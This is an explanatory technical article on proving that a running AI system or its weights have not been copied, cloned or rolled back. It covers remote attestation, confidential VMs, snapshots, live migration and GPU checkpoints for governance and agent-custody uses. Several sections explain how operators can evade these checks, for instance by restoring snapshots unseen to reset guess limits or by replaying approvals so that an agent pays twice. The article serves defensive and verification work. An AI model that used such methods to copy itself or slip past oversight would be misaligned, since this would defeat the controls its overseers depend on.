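# Verifying that a running AI system cannot be copied or rolled back: remote attestation, snapshots and their limits

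## What must be proved, and to whom

Whoever controls a computer can usually save the state of a running program, restore that state later, or start a second copy, and this includes AI systems. Some arrangements, such as an AI agent managing its own money or a treaty on dangerous models, only work if an outsider can be sure that nobody has done any of these things. The methods for verifying this come mostly from processor security and cryptography. Each covers part of what the outsider wants to know, and some parts cannot yet be verified well.

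The operator is whoever controls the hardware and the software that manages it, such as a cloud company, an AI developer or a government. The verifier is the outside party that wants proof about what the operator's machines hold and run, and does not fully trust the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the party under scrutiny the "prover". *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the IETF, the internet standards body, splits the outside party's role between a "verifier", which appraises the evidence, and a "relying party", which acts on the result. That split rarely matters for copying and rollback, so "verifier" can stand for both.

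A running AI system includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), the program that runs them, and a working state that changes from minute to minute. An AI agent is a system that acts through tools such as mail or payment services. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) count an agent's conversation history, workflow progress, permissions, variables in memory and file contents as state. Someone who copies only the weights gets a second system with the same abilities, while someone who also copies the state gets the same memories, passwords and half-finished tasks.

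AI systems often run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor creates virtual machines on a physical machine and shares the machine's processor, memory and disks among them. An operator who controls the hypervisor can ordinarily pause a virtual machine and save its memory to a file. The saved memory, with or without the disk's contents, is called a snapshot. Restarting the system from an older snapshot as if it were the latest is called rollback, and running two or more instances at once is called cloning. Security researchers call both forking, because both give one system two diverging histories.

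Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, illustrate the difference between rollback and cloning with a small example. A program starts in state s₀ and computes each new state from the old one and an input. Inputs i₁ and i₂ should take it to s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and then to s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). In a rollback, the operator stops the program after s₁, restarts it from s₀ and feeds it i₂. The program arrives at f(s₀, i₂), with no trace of i₁. In a cloning attack, the operator starts a second instance from s₀ and gives i₁ to one and i₂ to the other, so f(s₀, i₁) and f(s₀, i₂) exist at the same time. If i₁ was a payment out of an account, the money is still there in f(s₀, i₂).

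Describing the defences requires four more terms. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file or program; any change to the input changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another input with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A nonce is a fresh random number that the verifier sends with its question, so an answer containing it cannot be a recording of an old one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the rest of the computer, including its operator.

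In remote attestation, the verifier sends a nonce to the machine. Trusted components of the machine hash the loaded software, then sign the hash and the nonce with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

### Three uses of the proof

Some developers want to show that an AI agent has sole control of its accounts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, which presents an agent called tee_hee_he, explains that this is because nobody can check a developer's promise to forget a password. Anyone who can read the password in a snapshot can use it to take over the account. Cloning is a subtler problem. Wilde and colleagues point out that when a program's output is partly random, as a language model's usually is, the operator can launch several clones and keep the most favourable result. The agent would then have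 produced every word the account posted, but the operator would have chosen which words to post. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a design for giving an agent a cryptographic identity on a blockchain, does not treat duplication as necessarily a fault and leaves open whether to embrace it or rule it out.

Governments might want the proof to check compliance with an agreement that bars a model from running or being stored outside declared machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping such an agreement. They argue that many policy goals depend on monitoring every running copy of a model, which is hard because the monitors must first know of every copy. One approach they find promising is to stop the weights from leaving a data center and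 then watch that data center closely. A draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters, and to power chips off where verification could not give enough assurance. Both arrangements do little about a copy that has already left the monitored site.

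The third and most ordinary use is to limit attempts or spending. Suppose a program allows k guesses at a password before it locks. If the operator can restore the program to its state before the first guess, r rollbacks yield k(r + 1) guesses, and n clones yield kn. With a four-digit code and a limit of ten, 999 rollbacks are enough to try every code, and the program never counts more than ten guesses. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) lists as vulnerable both password managers and payment programs, where a payer who restores an old balance can spend the same coins again.

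AI agents make the problem worse than older software did. Banks and other services often use reference numbers to filter out repeated requests, which works as long as a restarted program sends the same request again. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored a test agent to a point just before a payment to a simulated bank. The agent made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as new. The agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The same study tested whether a used authorization could be reused. An employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, and directs it to delete another customer's data instead. Both attempts succeeded against a service that checked only the approval's signature. These are small trials on simulated services,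 but the cause is general. Wu and colleagues explain in their model of agent recovery that the agent returns to an earlier state while the outside world does not change back. They also produced a double payment on the agent framework LangGraph.

### Four claims

"Cannot be copied or rolled back" runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. The stated software runs on genuine hardware.
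2. It continues from its latest state.
3. No second instance of it is live.
4. No usable copy of it is stored anywhere else.

Each use needs a different set of claims. A limit on guesses needs claims 2 and 3, and a copy that never runs does not weaken it. An agreement to confine a model needs claim 4 above all, and for that purpose a copy of the weights counts as usable even without any working state. An agent's sole control of its accounts needs all four claims, and the keys and passwords are what must not exist elsewhere.

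Claim 1 is that there exists a genuine processor that held software with a certain hash after the verifier chose its nonce. One valid signature can establish that. The other three claims are that something does not exist, whether a newer state, a second instance or a file on some disk. Even a thousand valid reports from one machine cannot rule out a clone on another, because the clone need not send any reports. A second instance could also run on the same machine, and Wilde and colleagues note that TEEs give no support for distinguishing instances of the same program on the same platform, since both have the same hash.

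(Even claim 1 has a denial buried in it. The signature is worth something only if nobody has extracted the signing key, and MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft on checking confidential cloud machines, lists the integrity of those keys among its assumptions.)

A denial can be proved when there is a boundary to check. For claim 2, the boundary can be a single trustworthy record of the latest state, such as a monotonic counter, which can only go up. For claim 3, it can be a gate that every instance must pass before doing anything useful. Claim 4 has no natural boundary, since a disk can be anywhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) asks the operator to show that no undeclared work ran on a given cluster, but leaves undeclared hardware out of scope. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain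 advanced AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

A defence against rollback does not also stop cloning. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 applications built on SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, and found 14 that an operator could clone. Three of the 14 used a monotonic counter and were safe from rollback. Another seven stored no state, so there was nothing to roll back.

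Claims 3 and 4 also do not always hold together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists "single-instance enforcement" among the hardware safeguards against covert large-scale deployment of models whose weights are public. Anyone can download such weights, so claim 4 is false from the start, and hardware could at most limit how many instances run.

Buying a TEE does not settle these questions either. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, defines a TEE by three properties in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): outsiders cannot read the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. The definition does not limit the number of instances. The document describes rollback and replay as "grey areas" that some vendors cover and others do not.

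### Preventing a copy, detecting it, making it useless

A defence can prevent the operator from making a copy, reveal that a copy exists, or make the copy useless. SGX illustrates all three, and Briongos and colleagues describe the limits of each. The processor prevents live copying because it ties each encrypted page of memory to one protected program and does not assign a copy of that page to another. The operator can freely copy files of stored state, so SGX protects them by sealing, which encrypts the state under a key that depends on both the program and the machine. A sealed file is useless on a different machine, but a second instance of the same program on the same machine can open it.

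For that remaining case, the same researchers built a detector called CloneBuster. Each instance keeps data in an agreed part of the processor's cache and times its own access to it. If a clone is running, the two push each other's data out of the cache, and the resulting delays reveal the clone. The detector can find only clones on the same machine, and only while the program is running.

Another way to make a copy useless is to keep the decisive record out of the operator's reach. When Zheng and colleagues had the approval service keep its own list of spent approvals, it rejected every revived one. The operator could still roll back the agent's state, but gained nothing by it. This works well for payments and permissions, where an outside party has to cooperate anyway. It does little for weights, which anyone with a copy can run without outside cooperation. In practice, weights have to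 be encrypted to make a copy useless, and claim 4 then becomes a claim about the key. A 32-byte key is easier to confine to a chip than the roughly one terabyte of weights that *The Closing Window* gives for the largest open models, but it is also much easier to carry away.

Detection is the weakest of these where the harm cannot be undone, as when an inspector learns that model weights were taken out of the building last month. It is more useful against a double payment, which a bank can often reverse.

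### Three levels of adversary

The value of any of these defences depends on what the operator can do to the machine. Cloud security usually assumes that the operator controls only the software. MITRE assumes this adversary has full control of the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the disks, including the power to stop and start virtual machines and to read any memory outside the TEE, but cannot open the chip or break the cryptography. Some rollbacks require far less control. The employee in the approval test needed only access to the agent's rewind feature.

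An operator with brief physical access can also open the case. The Confidential Computing Consortium says confidential computing should address several such attacks, including reading chilled memory modules, tapping the wires between components, and plugging a malicious device into a port. MITRE excludes physical attacks because it considers them handled by the cloud provider's own security. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers and worries about a rogue administrator, but not when the provider itself is under suspicion. A developer who hosts an agent on an on-site machine also has physical access by default. For most of the uses above, it is therefore not enough to assume that the operator controls only the software.

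The strongest adversary is a state with access to the supply chain. It can spend months working on a chip in a laboratory, alter components during manufacture, or copy keys as the factory installs them. The Confidential Computing Consortium places all of these attacks out of scope. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand them.

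*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) instead sorts adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. Ansari argues that nobody should expect tamper-proof hardware. He proposes tamper-evident hardware, in which interference leaves traces that an inspector can find, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. This standard seems right for an agreement about how operators use their chips, where a broken seal can trigger a response before a violation has gone far. It suits claim 4 less well, because a single successful extraction completes the violation.

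## How a running AI system is copied or restored

Data centers copy and restore running programs every day to move them off a failing machine or to start new ones quickly. An operator who wants to clone or roll back an AI system can use the same tools. The operator needs to copy only the parts of the system's state that they can't recompute from the rest.

### The parts of the state

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words numbered from a fixed vocabulary. To produce a token, the program runs the text so far through the weights to get a probability for every possible token, then draws one at random using those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The draw uses numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that expands a short starting value (the seed) into a long sequence of random-looking numbers.

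The program keeps some intermediate results so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. Each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. The store of these lists is the attention cache, or KV cache. (Its keys have nothing to do with cryptographic keys.)

An agent also has state outside the model: the files and databases it writes, the memory of the tools it runs, its open network connections, and the passwords and cryptographic keys for its accounts. The table below gives sizes for a model with 70 billion weights that has processed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

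| Part of the state | Size | Can the operator recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 2 bytes each | 140 GB | No |
| Text so far | 213 kB | No |
| Attention cache for that text | 33 GB | Yes, from the weights and the text |
| State of the random generator | Bytes to a few kB | No, but a copy can run without it |
| Files, databases, running tools | Varies | Only by repeating the agent's actions |
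| Cryptographic keys | Often 32 bytes each | No |

The figure for the text assumes 17 bits per token, enough to number a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens. 100,000 tokens then take 1.7 million bits, or about 213 kB. For the attention cache, assume a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units that each store their own key and value) of dimension 128, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes

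2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. For 100,000 tokens this comes to about 33 GB, roughly 154,000 times the size of the text. A connection of one gigabit per second would carry the text in under 2 milliseconds and the cache in more than four minutes.

Whoever holds the weights therefore needs only the text to copy a running conversation, and ordinary logs keep that text. The log has to contain everything the model processed, including the developer's instructions, tool outputs and any reasoning hidden from users. The operator can record all of this. With the weights and the log, a second machine can rebuild the attention cache in one pass over the text and continue the conversation. The copy has the same memories, but it cannot log in to the agent's accounts unless the agent's keys appeared in the text.

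### How exact a replay is

The log reproduces the past conversation exactly, but a copy that continues from the log may produce different text from the original system. If the copy's random number generator starts from a different seed, it will soon draw a different token, and the two systems will then continue from different texts.

Saving the random number generator's state, or always choosing the most probable token, removes the differences caused by random sampling, but rounding can still cause outputs to differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split long sums among many processing units, and the order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, the software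 version and the number of requests handled together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the program picks when two are almost equally probable.

*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) describes the same problem for tools that record a program's GPU commands and replay them after a restore, where small discrepancies can accumulate over a long job. It cites Megatron-LM, a training framework whose developers intend runs to match bit for bit, but only in the same hardware and software environment. Copying the memory itself avoids the recomputation. *Execution-State Capsules* (2026) presents a system that saves, forks and rolls back a model's session as one object. The restored state matched the saved state byte for byte, and the language models tested then produced the same tokens.

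Whether a replay is exact hardly matters for most uses that need proof against copying, because a copy that words its next sentence differently still has the same abilities and conversation history. An operator who runs clones to keep the best answer wants them to differ. Exactness matters more to a verifier who checks a log by re-running it, because an honest operator's machine can fail a bit-for-bit comparison.

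### Snapshots and live migration of virtual machines

The operator can copy an agent together with its tools and keys by taking a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. The hypervisor saves the memory, the disk and the registers of the virtual processors (the values they are working on at that moment), so the machine can resume from exactly that point. Xia, Liu and colleagues note in *Defending against VM Rollback Attack* that a hypervisor can do this at any point during execution. The guest (the operating system and programs inside the virtual machine) does not detect it.

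Cloud companies also use snapshots to start many machines from one saved state, so each begins as an identical copy. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does this with Firecracker, a small hypervisor. In one such service, a Firecracker snapshot contains the memory of all running processes, the files on disk, and open network connections, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), an AWS paper, reports that restoring a Firecracker snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds.

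Live migration moves a virtual machine to another computer while it keeps running. Clark, Fraser and colleagues (2005), in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines*, built it for the hypervisor Xen in these steps:

1. The hypervisor copies all of the machine's memory to the destination, page by page (a page is a block of 4 kB), while the machine continues to run.
2. During the copying it write-protects every page. The first attempt to write to a page interrupts the guest for a moment, and the hypervisor notes the page as changed and allows the write.
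3. It copies the changed pages, then the pages that changed during that round, and so on. The rounds usually get shorter.
4. When little is left, it pauses the machine, sends the remaining pages and the processor's registers, and starts the machine at the destination.

In one test, Clark and colleagues moved a busy web server with 800 MB of memory. The first round sent 676.8 MB in 54 seconds, and the next two sent 126.7 MB and 39.0 MB. After several more rounds, 18.2 MB remained to be sent during the final pause, which lasted 210 milliseconds. They also moved a game server with six connected players, who could not notice the 60-millisecond pause. The method works less well when a program changes memory faster than the network can send the changes. A test program written to do this caused a pause of 3.5 seconds.

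Just before the destination starts, both computers hold a complete and consistent copy. The source may then discard its own, but nothing in the method forces it to. QEMU's *Migration framework*, the developer guide for a widely used program that runs virtual machines, tells developers not to change or destroy the source's state, because a failed migration has to resume there. QEMU can also send the migration data to a file, and it uses the same code to save snapshots. An operator can therefore turn a migration into a clone by keeping the source running, or into a snapshot by directing the data to disk. Xia and colleagues count cloning by migration among the forms of their attack. (Memory inside a TEE is harder to move, since, as Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management*, the extracted state is not directly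 reusable elsewhere.)

### Snapshots of files and tools

Storage software can take a snapshot of a disk without copying the whole disk. With copy-on-write, it leaves the existing data unchanged and writes all later changes elsewhere. The snapshot is mostly a record of which data was current when it was taken, and restoring it means ignoring the later changes.

AI developers have their own reasons to make copying and restoring fast. An agent that repairs software may try one solution, fail, and return to an earlier state to try another. Reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from the outcomes of its attempts, starts many attempts from the same state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a software-repair benchmark, one step of such a search changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files.

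DeltaBox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer and puts a new writable layer on top. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process as a template and makes new processes from it with fork, an operating-system function that copies only the table of where each memory page is. The operating system then duplicates a page only when one of the processes writes to it. DeltaBox started up to 64 copies from one template, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy.

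The restored files and memory have to come from the same moment. If an operator restores only the files, the running tools still have information in memory about files that no longer exist. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory together and restores the files before it resumes the process. These snapshots contain the agent's working environment, but the model may run on another machine.

### Checkpoints of GPU memory

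The weights and the attention cache of a running model sit mostly in GPU memory, which ordinary tools for saving processes do not cover. CRIU, an open-source tool, saves and restores Linux processes. Stoyanov and colleagues extended it to GPUs, using functions that NVIDIA and AMD have added to their drivers. On NVIDIA hardware a checkpoint and restore proceed as follows:

1. The tool blocks new commands to the GPU and waits for running ones to finish, by default for at most ten seconds.
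2. The driver copies the GPU's state into the computer's main memory and releases the GPU.
3. CRIU writes the process, which now includes the GPU's data, to disk.
4. To restore it, CRIU rebuilds the process, the driver loads the data back into GPU memory at the original addresses, and the tool unblocks the commands.

The restored process can run on a different computer. *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two tools to start more copies of a model server when demand rises. It keeps the checkpoint on shared storage, so any suitable machine in the cluster can load it.

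A checkpoint can be much larger than the part of it that is unique to one instance. NVIDIA's engineers cut the checkpoint of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB by leaving out the memory reserved for the attention cache, which was still empty. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, they stored the weights (74 GiB) separately from the rest of the process (6.7 GiB). Every instance of the model has the same weights, so an operator who already has them needs to save only the rest.

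The times below come from different machines and workloads, so they show orders of magnitude and do not rank the methods.

| What the tool saved | Time to save | Time to restore | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Firecracker virtual machine, without its disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Dong and colleagues |
| Agent's files and tools, in the E2B sandbox | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Dong and colleagues |
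| Agent's files and tools, in DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B during training, on one H100 GPU | 77 s | 39 s | Stoyanov and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b server, 129 GiB | Not reported | 119 s with standard CRIU, 15 s with a modified version | NVIDIA |

GPU checkpoints are getting faster. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, cut the time to save by 72.1% compared with NVIDIA's tool. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) saves a GPU process while it continues to run. Saving only the data that has changed since the last checkpoint is harder on GPUs than on CPUs, because GPUs lack the support for tracking which pages a program has written. Stoyanov (2026) explains in *Enabling Incremental Checkpointing for GPU Workloads* that every page looks modified once the driver has copied the GPU's data into main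 memory. Zeng and colleagues instead use the CPU to work out which data a GPU program changes, and their incremental checkpoints are 86.6% smaller.

Models that run across several GPUs are still hard to save and restore. *Foundry* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's driver cannot save memory that several processes share, so the driver's checkpoints do not directly work for these models. NVIDIA's server tool handled only single-GPU models in its experimental release of May 2026, but support for larger set-ups was planned. CRIUgpu saved training jobs on up to four GPUs in one machine, but it can restore them only on the same number and type of GPU.

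None of this gives a verifier much assurance, because operators of the largest models, which need many GPUs, can copy them without a GPU checkpoint. They can load the weights on a second cluster and feed in the same text.

### Why a restore leaves no trace inside the system

Xia and colleagues apply rollback to the password limit described earlier. Their guest blocks logins for a while after three failures or erases all its data after ten. It keeps the count of failures in memory or on disk, so each restore returns the count to zero. A check for tampering finds nothing wrong, because the guest's software works correctly and the snapshot is genuine and internally consistent.

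The guest cannot solve this by also counting restores, because restoring the snapshot resets that count too. Any test the guest runs for a restore is part of the earlier function f(s, i), where s is the state and i is the input. A restore returns the state to s, so if the input is also the same, the test gives the same result as before. Only an input from outside can reveal the restore, and the hypervisor normally controls the clock, the disk and the network connection. NVIDIA's server tool depends on such an input. The model server waits in a loop until another program creates a file to signal that the restore is complete.

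Forbidding restores is also hard, because operators suspend and resume virtual machines for good reasons. Xia and colleagues instead log every start, suspension, resumption and shutdown. A small trusted layer beneath the hypervisor keeps the log, and a security chip (a TPM) protects it from alteration. The layer allows a machine to be restored only to a logged moment. In the password attack, the customer would see the same snapshot resumed repeatedly. A single restore after a reported power failure is harder to judge, and the operator would have to provide other evidence of the failure. The design also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware.

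### Repeated random numbers

After a restore, a system can produce "random" numbers it has already used. Duplicating a virtual machine can also make its random numbers predictable (Corbet, 2022, *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks*). A pseudo-random generator in memory continues from the same point in every copy, so two clones may create the same secret key or supposedly unique identifier.

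Encryption can fail as a result. Several common methods encrypt a message m as c = m ⊕ z, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and z depends only on the key and a nonce. Suppose two clones encrypt different messages m₁ and m₂ with the same key and nonce. Anyone who sees both results can compute

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ z) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ z) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

and whoever knows m₁ then also knows m₂. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* cites successful attacks by Ristenpart and Yilek on TLS 1.0, an early version of the protocol that protects web connections, in virtual machines restored from reused snapshots.

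Repeated random numbers also weaken one defence against rollback. A guest could send a nonce to a trusted time server and ask for a signed reply, which would show that more time had passed than the guest's memory records. If the restored guest generates the same nonce as before, the operator can return the reply recorded during the first run.

The Linux kernel's random number generator is fairly well protected. Firecracker's *random for clones* explains that the kernel mixes in timer readings and output from the processor's hardware generator, so clones do not get identical results. But many programs run their own generators, and the abstract of a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM warns that these can return identical streams in two clones. AWS tells customers to create keys and identifiers only after a new machine has started, and supplies a modified version of the OpenSSL encryption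 library.

### The VM Generation ID

A cooperative hypervisor can notify the guest of a restore. The usual signal is the VM Generation ID, which Microsoft specified in 2012. The hypervisor places a random 128-bit number in memory that the guest can read, and replaces the number when it restores or clones the machine. The guest detects the change by comparing the current number with the one it read earlier. Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* lists Windows 8 and Windows Server 2012 among the first systems to support the feature.

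The UAPI Group's current specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, requires a virtual machine's generation ID to change after a snapshot restore, a recovery from backup, a cloning or a failover to a disaster-recovery copy. The ID stays the same through a pause, a reboot or a live migration, since these should leave only one machine with one history. When the ID changes, the guest can reseed its random number generators and replace its identifiers. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* adds that the guest can also mark its copies of distributed databases as out of date. Since version 5.18, Linux has reseeded its kernel random number generator when the ID changes.

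Even with an honest hypervisor, the guest has to process a notification before it reseeds its random number generator, so a program may use an old random number in the moment before that happens. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024), the slides of a FOSDEM talk, calls this "slightly racy".

The signal is useless if the hypervisor is dishonest. Warren (2017) told other QEMU developers that, in QEMU's version, the host is "in complete control of the data". An operator who restores an old snapshot can leave the old number in place, so the guest sees no change. The number also doesn't help a remote verifier, because it is unsigned. To be useful against the operator, the signal would have to come from something the operator cannot reset, such as a protected counter.

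The signal also covers only whole virtual machines. If an operator uses CRIU to restore one process inside a machine that keeps running, the machine's number does not change. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes a more general counter for Linux that tools like CRIU could also advance. This counter would still not reveal a copy rebuilt from the weights and the text, because that copy starts on a new machine with no earlier number to compare.

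## What a remote attestation report proves

The operator controls everything a restored virtual machine could check, so remote attestation relies on a component the operator cannot easily reprogram, such as a dedicated chip or part of the processor.

### Measured boot

The simplest version uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that holds signing keys and a set of registers for hashes. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM joins a new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

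new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and the measurement is the hash of a program or a settings file. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

During a measured boot, code built into the machine hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the boot loader, and the boot loader hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system). Each program extends the register before it starts the next one. If the three measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃ and the register starts at 0, it takes the values

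r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁), r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂), r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃).

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy function, H(old ‖ m) = (3 × old + m)² mod 101, where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The table compares the expected boot with one in which somebody has altered the boot loader, changing its measurement from 45 to 46.

| Step | Expected boot | Altered boot loader |
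|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware (m₁ = 12) | 43 | 43 |
| Boot loader (m₂ = 45 or 46) | 77 | 22 |
| Kernel (m₃ = 78) | 36 | 31 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each new value depends on the previous one. The order also matters, so measuring the kernel before the boot loader would give 58.

The altered boot loader can record a false measurement of the kernel, but it cannot remove its own measurement, which the firmware recorded before the boot loader started. To avoid detection, it must find a false kernel measurement that brings the register back to the expected value. This is easy with the toy function, where a measurement of 41 gives 36 again, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with SHA-256.

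Measured boot records the altered software but does not stop it from running, so somebody has to check the record. The machine usually also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier can apply the formula to the log, confirm that the result matches the register, and then see which component changed.

The same software produces the same final value every time it starts, on every machine that loads it. The value is therefore easy to check but contains no information about copies.

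### One attestation from start to finish

*RFC 9334* calls the machine that produces the evidence the "attester" and the measurements expected from approved software "reference values". It separates the verifier from the relying party. In the "background-check" arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the "passport" arrangement, the attester first sends its evidence to the verifier and then shows the result to relying parties.

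Cocos AI, a platform for running AI jobs in confidential virtual machines, uses the background-check arrangement, with the customer's own program as both relying party and verifier. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the procedure in their company's system:

1. The customer's program picks a random 64-byte nonce and sends it with its request for a connection.
2. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It computes d = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce), which is also 64 bytes long.
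3. The software asks the processor for a report and supplies d for a field that the guest may fill as it likes. The processor platform adds the measurements and signs the whole report.
4. The customer's program checks the signature. On AMD hardware, a key belonging to the individual chip signs the report, an AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. The customer has to trust the root key in advance.
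5. The program computes d again from its own nonce and the public key it received, and checks that the report contains the same value.
6. The program compares the measurements and firmware versions with a policy file of reference values.

If every check passes, the relying party can hand over a secret, which for an AI model is usually the key that decrypts the weights. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model's owner stores the weights encrypted, and a program called a key broker releases the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. A machine with the wrong software therefore cannot read the weights. However, a second instance of the right software would pass the same test, so the broker needs another rule for deciding whether to release the key again.

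The comparison in step 6 is only as reliable as the reference values. If the developer publishes the source code and a build process that always gives the same output, anyone can recompute the expected hash and read the code that produced it. A hash of unpublished firmware shows only that the firmware has not changed. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, asks cloud providers to let customers attest everything they have to trust, including the provider's own components.

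### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A server's TPM records the physical machine's software, including the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine has its own record. The processor platform hashes the virtual machine's initial contents as the hypervisor loads them, so the operator cannot start different software with the same hash.

| Report | Software measured | Other contents | Signer |
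|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Whatever programs extended its registers | Nonce | The TPM |
| Intel TDX | Initial contents of the virtual machine, plus four registers that software can extend later | 64 bytes chosen by the guest, platform version | Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial contents of the virtual machine | 64 bytes chosen by the guest, chip identifier, firmware versions, policy flags | AMD's security processor |
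| NVIDIA GPU | GPU firmware and settings | Nonce | The GPU, with keys that trace back to one fused in at manufacture |

The SEV-SNP measurement covers only what the hypervisor loaded at the start, so on that hardware Cocos AI also checks TPM registers for the boot loader and kernel.

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, which holds most of the weights. NVIDIA runs an attestation service that checks the GPU's report and the TDX or SEV-SNP measurements together. However, a dishonest operator could submit valid reports with the same nonce from one server's processor and another server's GPU, so software inside the confidential virtual machine has to link the two. This software checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted session with that GPU before sending any weights. The processor's report contains the software's hash, so the verifier can confirm that the software performs the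 check. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) reports that common formats for such joint evidence are still in draft at the IETF.

The arrangement is practical for large models. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers can protect a model spread over up to eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300, turning on the protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

### The case of tee_hee_he

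The agent tee_hee_he, which Nous Research built with the Teleport project at Flashbots, went online in 2024 with its own Twitter account and Ethereum wallet. Giving it sole control of the wallet was easy, because the agent's program could generate the private key inside a TDX virtual machine and never send it out. The Twitter account already had a password that the developers knew. Nous Research describes the handover:

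1. The program asked the developers for the address and password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to Twitter through an automated browser and changed that password too. It linked the Twitter account to the email account it now controlled, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. Any of these could have let a developer back in.
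3. It obtained an access token for posting, so that it no longer needed the browser.

Immediately after the password change, the program requested a TDX report with the account's username in the field for guest-chosen data. Anyone could check Intel's signature on the report, rebuild the software from the published code and compare its hash with the one in the report. They could then read the code to confirm that the program requests such a report only after locking the developers out. The virtual machine had no administrator login, although the developers could still switch it off.

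The developers published a single stored attestation report, which supports claim 1, that the stated software ran on genuine hardware. It shows that the program once reached the point after the password change, but not whether the program is still running, because a reader who downloads the report has not supplied a nonce. Phala, the company behind the framework that ran the virtual machine, overstated what the report proves when it wrote that "anyone can confirm" that the agent operated solely according to the public code.

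The report also did not cover the language model. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to models hosted elsewhere, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to execute them faithfully. Anyone who controlled the model's replies could have decided what the account posted without knowing any password.

The report provides no evidence for claim 2, that the system continues from its latest state. The agent kept its memory in a database inside the TEE. The software's hash and the username do not change as that database grows, so an older copy would match the same report.

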